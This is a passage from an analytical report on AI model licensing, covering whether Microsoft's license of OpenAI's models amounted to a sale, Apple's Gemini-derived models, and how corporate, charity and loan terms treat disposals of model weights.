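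In June Apple introduced five models that it described as "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Two run on Apple's devices and three on servers. Amar Subramanya, an Apple vice president for AI, said that the company had trained four of them on proprietary data and refined them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models", according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). His account confirms that Apple distilled Gemini. It is plausible that Google also delivered the weights, but the evidence is thin because Apple could have obtained the outputs through an interface.

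The fifth and most capable model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centers. Google owns the hardware, but Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that Apple keeps complete control over the Private Cloud Compute software and that its devices trust only software Apple has cryptographically approved. In principle, a lab could use similar methods to run its weights in a partner's data center without letting the partner copy them.

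Google seems to have given up little exclusivity. It still uses Gemini in its own products and sells access to other customers. Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, said that Apple uses "none of the models that Google deploys to its customers", according to Bloomberg's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026). If The Information's source is right, Google has kept nearly all its freedom to earn money from Gemini while letting Apple run and imitate the model on Apple's own machines.

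### The limits of taking a copy back

Contracts for confidential material often require the recipient to return or destroy it when the deal ends. If the material is model weights, this term stops the partner from lawfully using the original file, but it cannot reverse everything the partner gained from having it. It therefore does not fully restore the owner's position, the way returning a borrowed machine would.

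The lab has to rely on the partner to find and delete every copy, including backups and versions the partner's engineers have modified. The lab can demand a signed certificate or an audit, but auditors can only check the systems they know about.

The partner's staff also keep what they have learned after the partner deletes the model. They may know which data improved it, how its design handles long tasks and which modifications failed. Arrow observed that any productive use of information reveals at least part of it, and that people spread information when they move between firms. A confidentiality agreement can forbid the staff to disclose the lab's methods, but they will still remember which approaches are worth trying, and the lab would find it hard to prove that an engineer's next idea came from its model.

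Derived models cause the most serious problem. A fine-tuned model starts from the lab's own weights, so a contract can treat it as a modified copy and require its destruction. But a distilled model has new weights, so a partner could truthfully certify that it had deleted every copy of the lab's model and keep running a distilled model that learned most of what the original could do.

The lab can write the contract to cover students too, but it then has to identify them, which is difficult. Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, studied Apple's larger on-device model from the outside on a Mac, because Apple's license forbids reverse engineering. He measured the model's storage, memory and power use, and how it divided text into tokens, the small units that language models process. The only sign of Google's technology he could measure was that the model used the same vocabulary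 of 262,144 tokens as Gemma 3, one of Google's open-weight models. A lab that suspected an unacknowledged student would need much better evidence, and probably a court order to inspect the partner's training records.

Removing a student model from circulation could be harder than identifying it. Simon found that most of Apple's model sits in a 4.95 GB file on the Mac. If Google ever had a right to make Apple withdraw the model, Apple would have to send out an update and device owners would have to install it.

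Return-and-destroy terms are still worth having because they give the lab a clear claim against a partner that keeps using the weights, and they help show that the lab protects its trade secrets. But a veto holder who cares about control should decide before delivery, when refusing consent still prevents the partner from getting the model.

### Measuring value and control separately

Exclusivity is the better measure of how much value the owner loses, and delivery of the weights is the better measure of how much control it loses. The table shows how far the two losses can diverge across four deals that Halden, the invented lab, might make. It uses the market from the earlier example, in which Halden earns 2,500 if it sells alone, and leaves out whatever Halden receives for the license. It also assumes that partners can't pass the weights on, and that each organization holding a copy has an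 independent 2% chance of having it stolen in any year.

| Deal | Halden's profit from its own sales | Organizations holding the weights | Chance of a theft in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive right to sell the model through Halden's servers | 0 | 1 | 2.0% |
| Non-exclusive delivery to one competitor | 1,111 | 2 | 4.0% |
| Exclusive delivery to one partner | 0 | 2 | 4.0% |
| Non-exclusive delivery to five organizations that would never have been customers | 2,500 | 6 | 11.4% |

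Under the exclusive sales deal, Halden gives up all its own earnings from the model, but it still runs the model and can shut it down. The five non-exclusive deliveries cost it no sales, but they leave six organizations, including Halden, able to run and retrain the model. The 2% figure is invented, and a partner may well have better security than the lab, but unless security is perfect, every extra holder adds some risk. An exclusive license can also help with control, because it stops the lab from delivering the weights to anyone else.

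## Whether Microsoft's license amounted to a sale

No version of Microsoft's license was a functional sale, mainly because OpenAI could keep using and selling its models. A functional sale would have to give Microsoft substantially what a buyer would get. After a real sale, the buyer can carry on without the seller, and the seller can no longer use the asset or offer it to anyone else. Under every version of the license, Microsoft could probably have carried on with the models it already had. OpenAI also lost some value and some control through the license, because until April 2026 Microsoft had both copies of the models and exclusive rights over them.

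### The case that OpenAI had sold its technology

The most quotable evidence that the license amounted to a sale is also the weakest. Musk wrote in September 2020 that Microsoft had "essentially captured" OpenAI, but he was reacting to press reports about GPT-3 and had not seen the contract. The Microsoft notes from the following month are fragmentary. A January 2026 court order, which appears in FindLaw's *Musk v. Altman* (2026), quotes the unfinished phrase "we are effectively owning" from them, and the judge added that the missing word was "presumably" OpenAI. GeekWire reads the passage as a discussion of how the relationship looked to outsiders. Both remarks concern who controlled OpenAI as a company, not what Microsoft could do with the models.

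Nadella's statement after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 is better evidence because it is about the technology. He told New York magazine that if OpenAI disappeared tomorrow, "We have all the IP rights and all the capability," as The American Bazaar reports. He also said Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them." At the May 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, the plaintiff's lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned him about that last phrase as a possible sign of control. Nadella answered that he had been talking about the technology, according to Courthouse News. He also testified that the agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but no control over the company (Waters, 2026, *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI Amid Musk Lawsuit*).

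This explanation is a good reply to the charge that Microsoft ran OpenAI. But it doesn't show that OpenAI had kept its technology, since buying a factory gives no control over the company that sold it. If anything, the explanation supports the argument that the license was functionally a sale.

The contracts support part of what Nadella said in 2023. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) found that they required OpenAI to host all its models and services on Azure and to disclose certain information to Microsoft, though the published text omits what that information was. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman Day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026) reports that Microsoft also obtained the right to place 20 of its full-time employees inside OpenAI, with a future right to place one for every ten OpenAI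 employees. Staff working alongside OpenAI's researchers could learn methods they couldn't work out from the weights alone. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become the next IBM* describes Microsoft's $13 billion as "a down payment on a distribution monopoly", since Microsoft had the exclusive right to resell OpenAI's models through Azure.

"All the capability" was an exaggeration. Nadella was trying to reassure customers that their services would continue, and in the same days he was preparing to hire OpenAI's staff at an estimated cost of $25 billion. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he testified. Microsoft would not have needed those employees if the license had already given it everything it needed to build the next model. It could have kept running GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, but it probably could not have produced as good a successor on its own.

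If OpenAI had gone bankrupt, section 365(n) would probably have drawn the same line between existing models and later ones.

### What OpenAI kept

OpenAI's revenue is the best evidence against a sale. It rose from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to GeekWire, and Microsoft's license was exclusive for nearly all of that time. OpenAI could not have earned this by selling access to its models if it had already sold the models themselves. The 2023 agreement let it keep selling access. The Competition and Markets Authority describes Microsoft's license under that agreement as exclusive "save for identical rights retained by OpenAI", which makes it a sole license in the terms used here. In *Verson*, the case about know-how for metal presses, the court considered how much of the market the licensor could still serve, and OpenAI could still serve a very large part of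 its own.

The position before 2021 is less clear. According to the Competition and Markets Authority, Microsoft was at first solely responsible for commercializing new technology from the partnership, and OpenAI gained permission to commercialize some of it only in 2021. That would be close to a strictly exclusive license. But the court order on FindLaw describes a narrower right in the 2019 agreement, under which Microsoft could exclusively commercialize one model for one year, and OpenAI could not make that model open source during that year. Altman's October 2020 message to Musk also shows that OpenAI was itself offering access to GPT-3. Either Microsoft had agreed to this or the regulator's summary is broader than the contract.

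Microsoft's rights under the 2023 agreement were due to end in 2030, after about eight years, and OpenAI's supporters could also cite this as evidence that the license was not a sale. But the end date mainly protected the value of OpenAI's later models, and little of the value of the models that existed when the companies signed. If a model's remaining value halves every year, an eight-year license covers 99.6% of it, and if it halves every two years, the license covers 93.8%.

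The AGI clause protected later technology too. Accounts differ on whether Microsoft would have kept its rights in earlier models under the clause, but most of the evidence now suggests it would have. The Competition and Markets Authority found that the license excluded intellectual property relating to AGI, to which OpenAI retained exclusive rights. Piedmont Exedra likewise reports that the early agreements gave Microsoft no interest in technology developed after AGI, and GeekWire reports that a declaration of AGI would have cut Microsoft off from future models. The clause therefore kept OpenAI from committing all its future work to Microsoft, but it had no bearing on whether OpenAI had sold the models it had already delivered.

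Microsoft's lack of a board vote is a weaker argument than it first appears, because it again concerns control of the company. Michael Wetter, the Microsoft executive, testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights." The Competition and Markets Authority found that the 2019 and 2021 agreements had allowed Microsoft to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, but Microsoft never did so, and the right disappeared in 2023. Microsoft also had informal influence. While Altman was negotiating his return that November, he asked Nadella and Kevin Scott about possible board members, and they texted back objections to some of the names.

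OpenAI could have sold its technology even though it later negotiated an end to the exclusivity, because a seller can buy back an asset. The April 2026 amendment is more useful as evidence of what the exclusivity was worth. Microsoft gave it up in a deal that also ended Microsoft's revenue share payments to OpenAI, so the companies were treating exclusivity as something Microsoft held and could trade.

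### The UK decision on Microsoft's influence

The Competition and Markets Authority opened its investigation in December 2023, three weeks after Altman's dismissal, because Microsoft's part in his return suggested that it might have gained control over OpenAI. UK merger law distinguishes three levels of control:

| Level | What the acquirer can do |
|---|---|
| Material influence | Influence the company's policy, for example by vetoing proposals |
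| De facto control | Determine the company's policy without a controlling interest |
| Legal control | Control the company through a controlling interest |

Policy here means how a company behaves in its market, including its strategy and commercial aims. Microsoft accepted that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. OpenAI at first denied this, but later gave the regulator examples of how Microsoft could put pressure on it. Too much time had passed for the regulator to review the influence Microsoft acquired in 2019, so it could act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

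The UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided on March 5, 2025 that Microsoft had not gained control of OpenAI. It found that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" but could not determine OpenAI's commercial policy. The regulator considered three sources of influence: Microsoft's investment, its supply of computing power, and its intellectual property and commercialization rights. Computing power seems to have mattered a great deal to the outcome, since the regulator cited OpenAI's reduced reliance on Microsoft for computing when it explained its conclusion. In January 2025, while the investigation was still open, Microsoft had given up its exclusive right to supply new capacity in return for a right of first refusal, though it kept exclusivity for the computing behind OpenAI's API.

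On intellectual property, the regulator started from the view that license rights, particularly exclusive ones, can give a company influence or even control over an AI developer, as can a right to approve the developer's commercial deals. It then looked at how Microsoft had behaved. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about collaborating with another software company, whose product competed with one of Microsoft's. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the published decision does not explain why. The other company apparently built its product on OpenAI's ordinary API. OpenAI also discussed a deal with Apple that year, and Microsoft seems to have been content for it to proceed. The regulator weighed the signs of influence against other cases in which OpenAI had developed and sold its models independently.

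This decision cannot settle whether the license was a sale, because the regulator was examining who directed OpenAI. A lab could sell all its models outright and still set its own policy. The findings do affect how much weight to give OpenAI's retained right to sell. OpenAI formally had the same rights as Microsoft, but the restrictions on using them were strong enough that OpenAI took some commercial plans to Microsoft before going ahead.

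### Musk's lawsuit

*Musk v. Altman*, Musk's suit against OpenAI, Altman and others, challenged the license on different grounds. Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He argued that his donations created a charitable trust, which requires whoever holds the property to use it for a charitable purpose. He said the terms of his donations were that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. Microsoft was a defendant because it had allegedly helped OpenAI break those terms.

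An exclusive license is hard to reconcile with a promise of openness, especially if the license barred OpenAI from releasing a model for a year. Musk did not have to show that the license was a sale, because even a narrow license can breach a trust if it diverts the trust's property from its purpose.

The clearest transfer in the case was from OpenAI's nonprofit to its for-profit arm. After OpenAI created that arm in March 2019, the nonprofit moved "substantially all" of its intellectual property and all its employees there, according to the court order on FindLaw. The nonprofit still controlled the new company, but it no longer owned the technology directly. Someone with a veto over the nonprofit's disposals would have had a much stronger objection to this transfer than to Microsoft's license, which followed in July.

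Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring in March 2025 because the existence of a charitable trust "remains a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In January 2026 she sent the case to trial, holding that a donor can sue to enforce a charitable trust and that Musk kept this right even though he gave much of the money through intermediaries. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reports that she saw "considerable evidence" that Microsoft knew of wrongdoing, enough for a jury to consider. The record included a March 2018 email in which Kevin Scott wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans.

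The judge dismissed two other claims against Microsoft: that it had interfered with a contract between Musk and OpenAI, and that it had unjustly enriched itself. The second failed because Musk had no relationship with Microsoft resembling a contract. According to the Volokh Conspiracy's *Opinion Allowing Elon Musk's Claims Against OpenAI to Go Forward* (2026), Musk could still have asked for Microsoft's gains as a remedy if he had won on the claim that Microsoft helped OpenAI.

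On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the advisory verdict and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The jury answered only questions about time limits and did not rule on the allegations themselves, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals 134 billion OpenAI loss calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). Therefore, no court has decided whether OpenAI held its technology in trust or whether the license breached that trust.

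Musk's best-known remark about the license, a public complaint that Microsoft had captured OpenAI, may have counted against him. He made it almost four years before he sued in August 2024, and the time limit for suing was three years.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit because the outcome set a precedent "to loot charities" (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). The judge suggested that an appeal would struggle, since the deadline for Musk to sue is a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. Even a successful appeal might lead only to another trial. News outlets had reported no appeal ruling by early December 2026.

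### A verdict on each version

There is no ruling on the merits, so we have to judge whether the license amounted to a sale from its terms and from what each company could do under them. The table shows the answers to the two continuation questions for each version.

| Version | Could Microsoft continue without OpenAI? | Could OpenAI continue and deal with others? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | Yes with the models it had, but it would have struggled to replace OpenAI's researchers | It could sell its own products, almost entirely on Azure, but could not freely license anyone else |
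| October 2025 to April 2026 | Yes, and it could use OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI, within limits on computing power | It could buy computing elsewhere and develop some products with others, but Microsoft's rights stayed exclusive until AGI |
| Since April 2026 | Yes with models it receives through 2032, though its research rights are unclear | Yes, on any cloud |

Before October 2025, Microsoft held a sole license. In granting it, OpenAI gave up the power to license its models to Microsoft's competitors and, for most of the period, to choose its own cloud provider. It also gave Microsoft a copy of at least one model, GPT-3, and probably of the later ones. The license was still not a functional sale, because OpenAI stayed in the market as a seller and became one of the most valuable startups in the world.

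Most of the legal tests suggest that Microsoft's license was not a sale. In US patent law, OpenAI's continued use of the technology would carry little weight, but the 2030 end date would point strongly toward a license. The companies have not announced who could sue infringers or whether Microsoft could sell its rights, which are two of the most important factors. US copyright law offers the best argument for a transfer, because an exclusive license of the inference code would transfer part of the copyright regardless of how long it lasted. But a court might decide that the license was not exclusive if OpenAI kept identical rights. In the United Kingdom, a sole license would fall outside the statutory definition of an exclusive license.

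This conclusion is least certain for 2019 to 2021. If Microsoft was the only company allowed to commercialize the partnership's technology, OpenAI had temporarily given up most of its ability to earn money from it. A shareholder with a veto meant to protect value would have had a strong claim that the license needed consent, even though OpenAI had little revenue to lose at the time.

The version of the license in force from October 2025 to April 2026 gave Microsoft the most. OpenAI had previously kept AGI for itself, but this version covered models developed after AGI. If OpenAI had released an AGI system at the start of 2028, Microsoft could have used it for five years. If models lose half their value each year, those five years would cover 96.9% of the system's value, although Microsoft would have had to share the market once its exclusivity ended.

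The same agreement gave OpenAI commercial freedom, which it used six days after the deal closed to sign a seven-year, $38 billion contract for computing from Amazon. The new version was less like a sale in that OpenAI could more easily continue independently, but more like one in that Microsoft could use more of OpenAI's future technology. It was still not a functional sale, because OpenAI kept its own business and Microsoft's rights had an end date.

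However, the amendment was a disposal, because OpenAI gave up its exclusive claim to the most valuable technology it might ever build. A veto that applied only when a lab first granted a license would not have covered the amendment, nor would one that applied only if the revised license was more exclusive than the old one.

In terms of value, Microsoft has held an ordinary, though unusually broad, non-exclusive license since April 2026. Neither US patent law nor US copyright law would treat it as a transfer. The argument for a functional sale is weaker now than at any time since 2019.

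A veto holder concerned about control would see much less improvement. The companies have announced nothing to suggest that Microsoft returned any weights or lost its right to run and adapt them. OpenAI can also sell through other clouds, which may put its weights in more data centers, and it can give other partners their own copies. So although the amendment ended the best argument for a sale, it may have increased the number of organizations able to run the models.

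## How charters, charity law and loan agreements define a disposal of material assets

In October 2025 OpenAI gave Microsoft rights to future AGI models that OpenAI had previously reserved for itself. That was a disposal in the ordinary sense, but whether such a deal needs consent depends on how the relevant clause defines a disposal. A typical clause lists the acts it covers, such as a sale or a lease, and sets a minimum size, such as "substantially all" of the company's assets. A license can fall outside the clause because it isn't a listed act or because it doesn't meet the minimum size.

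### Delaware's rule on selling substantially all assets

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Under section 271 of the Delaware General Corporation Law, a board needs the approval of a majority of the voting stock to "sell, lease or exchange" all or substantially all of the company's assets.

In *Gimbel v. Signal Companies* (1974), a stockholder tried to stop Signal, a conglomerate that had started out in oil, from selling its oil and gas subsidiary for $480 million without a stockholder vote. The Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's company law disputes, held that a sale needs a vote if the assets are "quantitatively vital to the operation of the corporation" and the sale is out of the ordinary and substantially affects the company's existence and purpose. The subsidiary made up 26% of Signal's total assets, 41% of its net worth and about 15% of its revenue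 and earnings, which the court did not consider vital. Signal also bought and sold businesses regularly by then, so selling this one did not change what kind of company it was.

Seven years later the same court applied a much lower threshold. In *Katz v. Bregman* (1981), it blocked Plant Industries from selling a Canadian subsidiary that held about 51% of the company's assets and generated about 45% of its sales, because shareholders had not voted on the sale.

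*Hollinger Inc. v. Hollinger International* (2004) moved the test back toward the statute's wording. Hollinger International, a newspaper company, wanted to sell the group that published London's *Daily Telegraph*, which accounted for somewhat more than half of the company's value. Its controlling stockholder demanded a stockholder vote. Vice Chancellor Leo Strine refused to require one, reasoning that "substantially all" means "essentially everything" and that stockholders would still own a profitable business built around the *Chicago Sun-Times*.

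No leading Delaware decision settles whether section 271 covers an exclusive license, so a court would have to start from the statute's three verbs, "sell, lease or exchange". An exclusive license for a fixed period looks a lot like a lease, since the licensee pays to use property that it must eventually give up. A perpetual, fully paid-up license looks more like a sale. A lab could respond that the legislature listed three acts and left out licenses. California's equivalent statute for business corporations, by contrast, ends its list with "or otherwise dispose of".

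Delaware company law generally helps the lab here. In *Hariton v. Arco Electronics* (1963), Arco sold all its assets for another company's shares, distributed the shares and dissolved. A stockholder argued that this was in effect a merger and that Arco had avoided the rights stockholders would have had in one. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the deal because Arco had followed the rules for a sale of assets, even though a merger would have had the same result. While patent courts look past a contract's label to what it grants, a Delaware court is more likely to let a company choose among legal forms and to apply only the rules for the form it chose.

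*Hariton* does not settle the argument, because section 271 applied to Arco's sale and Arco's stockholders voted on it. A lab that licensed everything it had without a vote would avoid section 271 altogether. Halden, the invented lab, has granted a cloud company a perpetual license that excludes even Halden. A judge who believed that this left Halden without a business might well call it a sale, but Halden's stockholders could not be confident of winning.

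Even if licensing counts as a disposal, Microsoft's license would have been too small to meet the test. OpenAI still had a large business of its own, so it had not disposed of essentially all its assets.

After *Hollinger*, the legislature clarified in 2005 that a parent's assets include those of its wholly owned subsidiaries. A lab therefore can't avoid a stockholder vote by having such a subsidiary hold and sell its weights. But the parent can transfer assets to the subsidiary without a vote, and such transfers have caused lenders serious trouble.

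### Exclusive licenses in venture capital charters

Venture capital investors have long written exclusive licenses into their deal terms. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), a US industry group, publishes model documents that many startups adapt. Its standard definition of a "Deemed Liquidation Event" includes most mergers. It also includes any "sale, lease, transfer, exclusive license or other disposition" that covers all or substantially all of what the company owns.

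Venture investors usually hold preferred stock, which entitles them to get their money back before the founders and employees receive anything. That right normally applies when a company is wound up, and the definition exists to extend it to deals that have much the same effect.

Suppose investors put $10 billion into Halden for 20% of its shares, and in a liquidation they can take either their money back or their share of the proceeds. Halden then grants its $30 billion exclusive license. If the license is a deemed liquidation, the investors take $10 billion, since 20% of the proceeds would be only $6 billion. If it isn't, Halden keeps the $30 billion, and its managers can spend it on a new line of business that the investors never agreed to fund. Under the model terms, a company that doesn't dissolve within 90 days of an asset deal that counts as a deemed liquidation may have to use the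 proceeds to buy back the investors' shares.

Licenses belong in the definition because a startup with only one valuable asset can license it and leave investors in the same position as a sale would. For example, a biotechnology company with a single promising drug can license it exclusively to a large manufacturer, collect the payments and shrink to a few employees, without ever selling the drug or the company.

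By itself, the definition only triggers a payment, which investors can agree to waive. A separate term, also standard, gives preferred stockholders a veto by requiring their consent before the company carries out a deemed liquidation.

Investors have good reason to want the charter to name the license expressly. Omneon, a video technology company, merged with Harmonic in September 2010. Earlier that day, it had converted its preferred shares into common stock with the approval of a majority of the preferred holders. Open Casebook's *Term Sheets* recounts that one group of investors sued for the difference between their promised preference and what the merger paid them. They argued that the conversion was part of a "Liquidation Event" under the charter. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled against them in 2012 because Delaware courts read preferences strictly and don't extend them to transactions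 the charter's wording doesn't cover.

NVCA's model *Certificate of Incorporation* omits a general promise not to impair investors' rights, on the ground that careful attention to the specific terms makes a "vague catchall" unnecessary.

The standard definition still has gaps for model licenses. It keeps the high threshold of "all or substantially all", so an exclusive license of one model in a range of six may fall below it. It is also unclear whether "exclusive" includes a sole license like the one Microsoft held until April 2026. An investor would point to the companies' own use of the word "exclusive", but OpenAI would reply that it was selling the same models itself. A non-exclusive license could count only as an "other disposition", and a court would probably hesitate to read that phrase so broadly when the drafters had specified exclusive licenses a few words earlier.

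### Charity law and OpenAI's nonprofit

A charity has no stockholders to vote on a disposal, so states give their attorneys general a supervisory role. Section 5913 of the California Corporations Code requires a public benefit nonprofit to notify the attorney general 20 days before it "sells, leases, conveys, exchanges, transfers or otherwise disposes of" all or substantially all of its assets, unless the transaction is in the usual course of its activities. The listed acts are broad enough to cover an exclusive license and perhaps other licenses.

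The rule has little direct effect on OpenAI's licenses because it applies to nonprofits incorporated in California, and OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. The nonprofit also no longer owns the models. Its main asset is its stake in the company, so it doesn't directly dispose of anything when the company licenses a model. The nonprofit's own transfer of its technology in 2019 is therefore the event in OpenAI's history that best fits the wording of section 5913. That transfer also featured in Musk's charity claims.

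California can still protect a charity incorporated in another state. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* argued that the attorney general had jurisdiction because OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California and worked mainly there. When OpenAI sought to restructure in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware used their powers to negotiate commitments.

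### What OpenAI promised in October 2025

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the provision closest to a material asset clause. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of shares, Class N, in the operating company. As long as it does, the company needs its prior written approval to agree to "any Deemed Liquidation Event or any sale of material assets" of the company and its subsidiaries, taken as a whole. The memorandum doesn't define either term and leaves the details to other documents.

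"Deemed Liquidation Event" is a venture capital term. If it has its usual meaning here, the foundation can veto an exclusive license of substantially all of OpenAI's technology. The provision on material assets has a lower threshold, since an asset can be material without being nearly everything OpenAI owns, but it covers only sales. An exclusive license of a single important model could therefore fall outside both provisions, because it would be too small to count as a deemed liquidation and would not be a sale.

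The foundation could argue that "sale" should include a functional sale, because otherwise the company could permanently give up its best model and keep only the title. That is a reasonable reading of a clause meant to protect a charity, but the neighboring phrase weakens it. When a contract covers exclusive licenses in one phrase and says only "sale" in the next, courts tend to assume that the drafters intended the difference. The argument would probably succeed for a license like Halden's but fail for a six-year license that left OpenAI free to use the model.

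The approval right also came too late for the most important license. OpenAI announced Microsoft's extended rights on the day it completed the restructuring, as part of the same set of deals. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group of critics that includes former OpenAI staff, notes that Microsoft's earlier rights had excluded AGI, which left open the possibility that OpenAI would choose not to commercialize it. The critics conclude that the nonprofit now has no right to govern AGI beyond its say over safety and its power over the company's directors.

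None of the changes the companies announced in 2026 clearly required the foundation's approval under this clause. The April amendment made Microsoft's license less exclusive. Amazon got the right to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's agent platform, but did not buy the platform.

Other promises in the memorandum could restrict a license indirectly. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee effectively has the right to approve company actions on safety and security, and it can halt a model's release. Sending weights to a partner that cannot protect them is a security decision, so the committee could probably object to the delivery even if the license is not a sale. In security decisions like this one, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the stockholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed the commitments in September and still described this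 duty as the most important of the 20 that the attorneys general had secured.

This committee comes closer to having a control veto than anything in the asset clause. It can act on a non-exclusive license, which the asset clause almost certainly doesn't cover. Outsiders can't easily judge the limits of its powers, because Not For Private Gain found that they are either loosely defined or set out in documents that OpenAI has not published. The committee has no obvious basis for objecting to a license that is safe but underpriced.

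OpenAI must also give the foundation free access to its research, intellectual property and models, to the extent that the foundation reasonably needs them for its mission. A strictly exclusive license, which shuts out even the owner, could prevent OpenAI from keeping that promise unless the license made an exception for the foundation. OpenAI can't end the access agreement without the foundation's written consent. The foundation could therefore object to such a license as a breach of that agreement, whether or not it counted as a disposal.

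The attorney general's right to advance notice is narrower than the foundation's right of approval. The foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to any of the following:

- a change of control of the company
- a change to the company's mission
- a charter amendment that materially weakens the Class N shares
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The list includes neither a sale of material assets nor a license. OpenAI would have to warn the attorney general before moving its head office to Texas, but not before licensing its best model to a partner. Senior company officials must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, so the office might learn about a license then, possibly after OpenAI had signed it.

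Delaware's commitments have the same gap. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which a license normally does not involve. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Her office could sue if the foundation's directors breached their duties by approving a ruinous license, but the listed commitments do not guarantee that she would learn of it in time.

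Who exercises a veto matters as much as what it covers. In November 2025, all but one of the OpenAI foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, according to Not For Private Gain. Mostly the same people would therefore approve a model license as company directors and then decide, as foundation directors, whether to consent to it. OpenAI promised to add a second foundation director who doesn't sit on the company's board within a year, and to train the directors who sit on both boards in their duties to each.

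### Anthropic's share classes

Anthropic's summary of its share classes for new investors describes rights to elect directors and to vote on general stockholder matters, but no separate right to consent to a sale or license of its models. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's directors, was designed from the start around a special class of shares, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains. Those shares carry no vote on general stockholder matters.

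If Anthropic proposed an exclusive license of all its models, the trust would therefore influence the decision first, and indirectly, through the directors it had elected. Stockholders would then vote on the license if section 271 applied. After the public offering, the co-founders' Class F share will carry enough votes to approve or block the license, whatever the other stockholders want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as also letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

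Anthropic's strategic business partners mostly hold Class N shares (unrelated to OpenAI's Class N shares), which have no vote except where the law requires one. One advantage of this arrangement is that a partner seeking a broad model license could not use these shares to help approve it.

An investor's right to treat a license as a deemed liquidation normally ends in a public offering, because preferred stock usually converts into common stock. Public stockholders then have to rely on section 271, which lists fewer types of disposal.

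### J.Crew and the lenders' response

Lenders have the most practical experience with disposals of intellectual property. The turning point was a deal by J.Crew, an American clothing retailer with a term loan of about $1.5 billion. The loan agreement limited what J.Crew could do with its assets, but the limits did not apply to its "unrestricted" subsidiaries, whose property did not secure the loan.

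In December 2016 J.Crew moved 72.04% of the rights in its US trademarks toward such a subsidiary. The oddly precise figure came from the loan agreement:

1. One exception let J.Crew invest up to $150 million in subsidiaries that had not guaranteed the loan, and another allowed a further $100 million of investments.
2. J.Crew valued 72.04% of the trademarks at $250 million, which used up both exceptions exactly, and transferred them to a subsidiary in the Cayman Islands.
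3. A third exception had no dollar limit. It let a subsidiary of that kind pass on whatever it had received to an unrestricted subsidiary.

J.Crew then used the trademarks to support new debt, which it offered to creditors of its parent company. Some of the original lenders sued, though most accepted a settlement in 2017. The company filed for bankruptcy in 2020.

J.Crew transferred title to its trademarks to a subsidiary, but its shops kept using the name because the operating business took a license from that subsidiary. The lenders lost out because their security depended on title. Halden did the reverse when it kept title and gave away the use of its model. A clause would cover both deals only if it applied to transfers of use as well as transfers of title.

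Lenders responded with "J.Crew blockers". A typical blocker forbids the borrower from transferring material intellectual property to an unrestricted subsidiary, or from reclassifying as unrestricted a subsidiary that owns such property. Many blockers now also cover exclusive licenses. Otherwise, a borrower could keep its trademarks but give an unrestricted subsidiary the exclusive right to use them, which would move most of their value beyond the lenders' reach.

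Borrowers soon found other ways to move assets out of lenders' reach. In 2024 Pluralsight, a software training company owned by the private equity firm Vista, moved intellectual property into a subsidiary and borrowed about $50 million from Vista against it. The subsidiary had not guaranteed the main loan, but it was a restricted subsidiary, so a blocker that mentioned only unrestricted ones would not have stopped the transfer.

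A blocker also applies only to transfers within the borrower's group. Halden's cloud company is outside the group, so the loan's general limit on disposals would apply instead. Large corporate loans often allow a disposal if the borrower receives fair market value, takes at least 75% of the price in cash, and uses the money to repay debt or reinvest in the business. Halden's $30 billion license might easily meet those conditions. They suit a lender, which is concerned with the models only until it is repaid, but they would not help a government find out who could run the models.

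### Permitted licenses in venture loans

Loans to startups are usually stricter. A startup may have little to offer as collateral except its technology, and it often refuses to pledge that. The lender may instead accept a promise not to pledge the intellectual property to anyone else and a ban on transferring any of the startup's property. A software company could not operate under a complete ban, so the agreement lists the licenses it may grant.

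Silicon Valley Bank's standard loan agreement, which many startups have signed, lets the borrower grant non-exclusive licenses in the ordinary course of business. It also permits exclusive licenses that could not result in a legal transfer of title. These may be exclusive in respects other than territory, such as industry, but they may be exclusive by territory only for particular areas outside the United States.

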